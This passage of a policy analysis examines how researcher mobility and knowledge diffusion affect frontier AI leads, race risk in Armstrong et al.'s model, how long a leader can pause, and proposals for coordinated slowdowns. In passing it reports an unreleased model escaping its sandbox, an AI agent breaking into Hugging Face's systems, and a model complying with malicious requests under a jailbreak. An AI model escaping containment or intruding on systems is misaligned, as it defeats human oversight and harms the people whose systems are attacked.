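The American range is based on the 7 to 11 months it takes a secret to leave OpenAI or DeepMind, divided among three rivals. The lower Chinese figure uses the nine-year wait for a direct move, divided among four companies. The higher Chinese figure assumes that four American companies know the secret.

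The least certain input is the share of leavers who can re-create a secret, which is set at 30%. If the share is only 10%, stopping all moves would add 0.8 to 1.4 months to the American follower's lag, even if nothing replaced them. A ban on moves would also stop leaders from recruiting from followers. Two other factors could make moves matter more than the table shows. The table leaves out the general skill that recruits bring. An American follower with plenty of chips may also do its own research at more than half the leader's pace, and departures would then explain more of what it learns from the leader.

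The estimate for China would be much higher if the first company to get a secret always published it and the secret was already common in America. But a secret that widespread would probably also reach China in other ways. The estimate also excludes researchers who trained in America years ago and now contribute to China's own research.

A six-month lead would therefore probably last one to three months longer over an American rival, and zero to one month longer over a Chinese one, if researchers stopped moving while chips stayed the same and rivals could still learn in other ways. Nobody has measured this effect directly, so these ranges are inferences from rough rates and a simplified model. The American range is close to the 1.5 to 3 months suggested by scaling down the Fuchs case, but this adds little confidence because both calculations rest on loose assumptions.

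## What short leads do to racing and to time for safety work

A leader can spend an extra one to three months testing its models, or it can use that time to get further ahead. Its choice depends partly on how soon a rival could overtake it. A short lead can therefore make AI more dangerous even if the leader would prefer to be careful.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described this choice with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

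score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 1, so a victory for the leader is worth nothing to the follower. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would avoid disaster almost 30% of the time. To remove this incentive, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, because the follower could then at best tie, and only by taking no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5,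 the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

The choices that teams settle on depend on what they know. With n teams, and no safety level above 1, they are:

- If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ / (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses s = c / (e × (n − 1) + 1).
- If every team knows every ability, the leader chooses s = its advantage in ability / e.

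The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 2, which means that ability varies over twice as wide a range as precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any ability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether cutting precautions would win the race still knows that cutting them would raise the risk. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now run the same tests on their own models and their rivals', so the last two columns describe their situation better.

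More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These percentages are useful only for comparing situations, because the model is simpler than a real race. In the model, each team chooses its precautions once, while real companies adjust as they go. Every precaution also slows a team down, though in practice some safety work makes the product better. Finally, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but in reality an unsafe company that is behind can also do harm.

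*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology, and varies how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead improved the odds more. Revealing rivals' abilities could raise or lower the risk, because states compete less if they turn out to be far apart in ability and harder if they turn out to be close.

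Companies a few months apart are more likely to find that they are close. But small leads don't seem to matter much in AI now. The leader has changed repeatedly, and the companies behind still win customers. A small lead could matter more if better models speed up research so much that the lead grows by itself.

### What departing researchers change

Researchers who change employers narrow the differences in ability between teams, which amounts to lowering µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and all abilities known, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Recruits also tell their new employer how far the old one has got. For the same two teams with µ at 2, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own ability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

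Researchers who leave to start a third competitor raise the risk from 42% to 53%. The risk falls when founders give up and rejoin a leader, as some of Thinking Machines' founders did. The effect of these moves on enmity between companies is harder to guess. Former colleagues at different companies may trust each other more, but expensive poaching could cause resentment.

By these calculations, mobility mostly makes the race more dangerous, but a follower catching up does not always make it worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and closely matched, the shared risk falls when the follower catches up, probably because it then has less to gain from taking risks.

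### How long a leader can stop

The steady-gap model gives a rough figure for the safety margin, the time a leader can spend on testing and safeguards without being overtaken. In the earlier example, the leader improves by 14 points a year, the follower gains 7 points a year from its own research, the diffusion rate d is 1 and the gap is 7 points. The follower is also improving by 14 points a year in total, and if it kept up that pace after the leader stopped, it would draw level in six months.

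It actually takes about eight months, because the follower runs out of things to copy. As the gap shrinks, so does the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. After six months it is still 1.5 points behind and improving by only 8.5 points a year. If h is the follower's own research in points per year, the general formula is

time until the follower draws level = ln(1 + d × gap / h) / d years

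which here gives ln(2), or 0.69 years. The next table shows how the answer changes with the diffusion rate if the gap has had time to settle.

| Diffusion rate per year | Gap when the leader stops | Lag when the leader stops | Time until the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 points | 12 months | 16.6 months |
| 1 | 7 points | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 3 months | 4.2 months |

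Doubling the diffusion rate therefore halves the safety margin. If the rate doubles only when the pause begins, the gap is still 7 points and the follower needs 6.6 months. The rate could double then if ambitious researchers left because their company had stopped building better models.

Under the previous section's estimates, ending all researcher moves would lengthen the pause by about two to three months against an American follower and by at most half a month against a Chinese one. This assumes that other channels would replace half of what departures contribute.

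A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it improves by 7 points a year instead of 14, the follower's own research only matches the leader's pace, so the follower gets closer without overtaking. The gap shrinks to 2.6 points after a year and 0.9 after two. If the leader permanently moved a fifth of its research effort to safety and its progress fell by a fifth, its lead would settle at 4.5 months.

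These figures are for a follower six months behind, but the margin depends on the nearest rival. In August OpenAI was 0.8 points behind Anthropic on Epoch's index. If its own research added 12 points a year, OpenAI would have drawn level about three weeks after Anthropic stopped, whether the diffusion rate was 1 or 2. Tighter control of staff would gain a leader in that position almost no extra time.

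OpenAI has since paused some of its own work. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was still among the leaders in early December.

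Some safety work can continue while a developer keeps improving its models, as with Anthropic's programme to secure important software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox, with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The time for this kind of work depends on how long other models take to catch up. Defenders had about half a year before the open-weight K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

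### The case for a longer lead

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could and should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls, stopping distillation and adopting AI faster. If Chinese developers are level or close behind, it expects companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed if America is far ahead. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but its argument that a close race leads to haste agrees with the race models.

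Such a lead would be hard to get. With a diffusion rate of 1, even a follower that did no research would be only 12 months behind. If the follower did research at half the leader's pace, the diffusion rate would have to fall to 0.5 for a 12-month lead and to 0.25 for a 24-month lead. Tighter chip controls could also slow the follower's research. If they reduced it to a quarter of the leader's pace and the diffusion rate fell to 0.5, the lead would be 18 months.

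Researchers' direct moves to China add so little to the diffusion rate that visa and travel controls can't reduce it much. Most of the reduction would have to come from limiting diffusion through distillation, publications and other channels.

Secrecy and tighter control of staff could protect a lead more against American rivals than against foreign ones, because American rivals hire from the leaders far more often. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge private where enmity between them is high or ability matters a lot. But strictly limiting which staff can see which work can slow the leader's research enough to shorten its lead, and nothing obliges a company to spend any extra months it gains on safety.

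### What secrecy costs

The more a company hides, the harder it is for outsiders to check how it uses its lead. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, for example, kept much of the evidence from readers. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a similar danger between countries, where one country's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

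*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. In it, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. This conflicts somewhat with keeping secrets in compartments, because evaluators have to learn secrets to do their job. If ten evaluators joined 50 employees who knew a secret, and were as likely as staff to leave for a rival, the average wait for a leak would fall by about a sixth. Contracts could limit where evaluators work next, and a sixth seems a small loss in return for an outside check on what the company says about itself.

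Keeping researchers from moving would also slow the spread of safety methods. Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In CAISI's tests, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. An engineer who has built safeguards against such requests could help a trailing lab avoid many mistakes.

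A leader loses little when a rival copies its safeguards, since a disaster at the rival would hurt the leader too. But an engineer who takes knowledge of those safeguards to the rival may also know how to train better models. Companies can publish safety methods without publishing how to train better models, though some of the safety skill probably comes from practice, such as knowing where to look when a model behaves oddly in a test.

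### When rivals are close enough to bargain

Critics of Anthropic's strategy doubt that a lead is worth so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it would have to last, how a small advantage in models would become a military one, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A lead that Americans see as time for caution could look like a threat to China, which might then take more risks to catch up.

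Countries that are nearly level in AI may find it easier to agree on limits, since neither can count on winning and both have something to give up. A country far ahead may see no need for limits, and one far behind may suspect that limits would keep it behind. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to negotiate more seriously if it is well behind.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. They suggest that when the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is barely ahead has little to offer and may fear losing first place by sharing, while a leader far ahead may have little to gain from a deal.

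The model does not express these limits in months, so we can't use it to judge whether a six-month lead is suitable. It does suggest that the leader could deliberately give up part of its lead by sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint, whereas the other plans treat diffusion only as a leak. Researcher exchanges could be one way to share that knowledge, but travel controls in both countries would get in the way.

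### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

American officials became less confident in the US lead after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then beat the best American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, surprising many in Washington.

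That impression was exaggerated. K3 was 4.4 months behind on Epoch's index, and UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking. But false reports of parity can do some of the same harm as real parity, because a leader that believes it is barely ahead has the same reason to cut precautions. Better measurements would help here, although the race models imply that such measurements could do harm when rivals really are level.

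According to Axios, stricter safety rules could slow American companies while China speeds up, but looser ones could let dangerous capabilities out. The government had already imposed delays in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). A sales ban costs the company revenue, but its researchers can keep working, and rivals can't collect answers from a model that nobody outside the company can use. A sales ban therefore shortens the lead much less than a pause in research would.

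Much of the response to K3 concerned the Chinese models themselves. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* (Feng, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to ban such models in the United States. In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry objected in a statement carried by Xinhua (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

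A ban on using Chinese models does little to lengthen the American lead, because it doesn't stop Moonshot from hiring, reading papers or collecting answers. It could slow Moonshot's research a little by reducing its income. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) warns that a wider ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. The commentary points out that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used a Chinese model to defend itself when an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July.

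### Slowing down together

Two developments persuaded Amodei that AI companies must slow down: the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could hijack computers across the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

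No leader can get a year for safety work by pausing unilaterally, because a serious rival is only a few weeks behind. If a follower's own research runs at half the leader's pace, the safety margin is about 1.4 times the lag. A one-year pause would then require a lead of almost nine months over every serious rival, and a two-year pause would require more than 17 months.

Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then to seek a wider agreement. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, and that the US and Chinese governments did not take up the plan.

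If only American companies slowed down, China's progress would determine how long the plan could last. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown would hand China the lead. Whether it would depends on how much the companies slow down. If they all worked at half speed for two years, they would make one year's normal progress, which would gain Amodei's extra year, and a Chinese follower that started six months behind would still be about a point short. But if the follower's research sped up from 7 points a year to 10, it would take the lead after about 14 months. The plan could therefore work with today's lead, but with almost no room for error.

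On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's summary, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

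OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

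Davidmanheim objects that simple comparisons of perplexity would be unfair. Developers usually calculate it per token, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with an average loss of 1.4 per word. The one that uses a single token per word has a log-perplexity of 1.4, while the one that uses two has a log-perplexity of 0.7 and seems to have reached Pachocki's range. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but developers could still make considerable progress without crossing a limit on perplexity alone. Ivanov found that open-weight models kept improving even when their base versions predicted text equally well.

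In principle, companies that keep to a common limit need no lead over each other. But those that reach it first have to wait while the others catch up. If the agreement then broke down, the race would restart with almost no gap between the leaders, which is the most dangerous starting point in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A follower that never signed the agreement and was 7 points behind would reach the limit about eight months after the leaders, and would be about 2 points past it four months later. If the safety milestone took longer than eight months, the signatories would have to accept being overtaken or give up the limit.

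The lead also matters less than how quickly others notice a violation. A company that secretly resumed its normal pace of 14 points a year would gain 3.5 points in three months, half the current gap between the frontier and a follower six months behind. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. Researchers who change jobs could also help, because a company that secretly broke the limit would have to rely on everyone who left to keep quiet.
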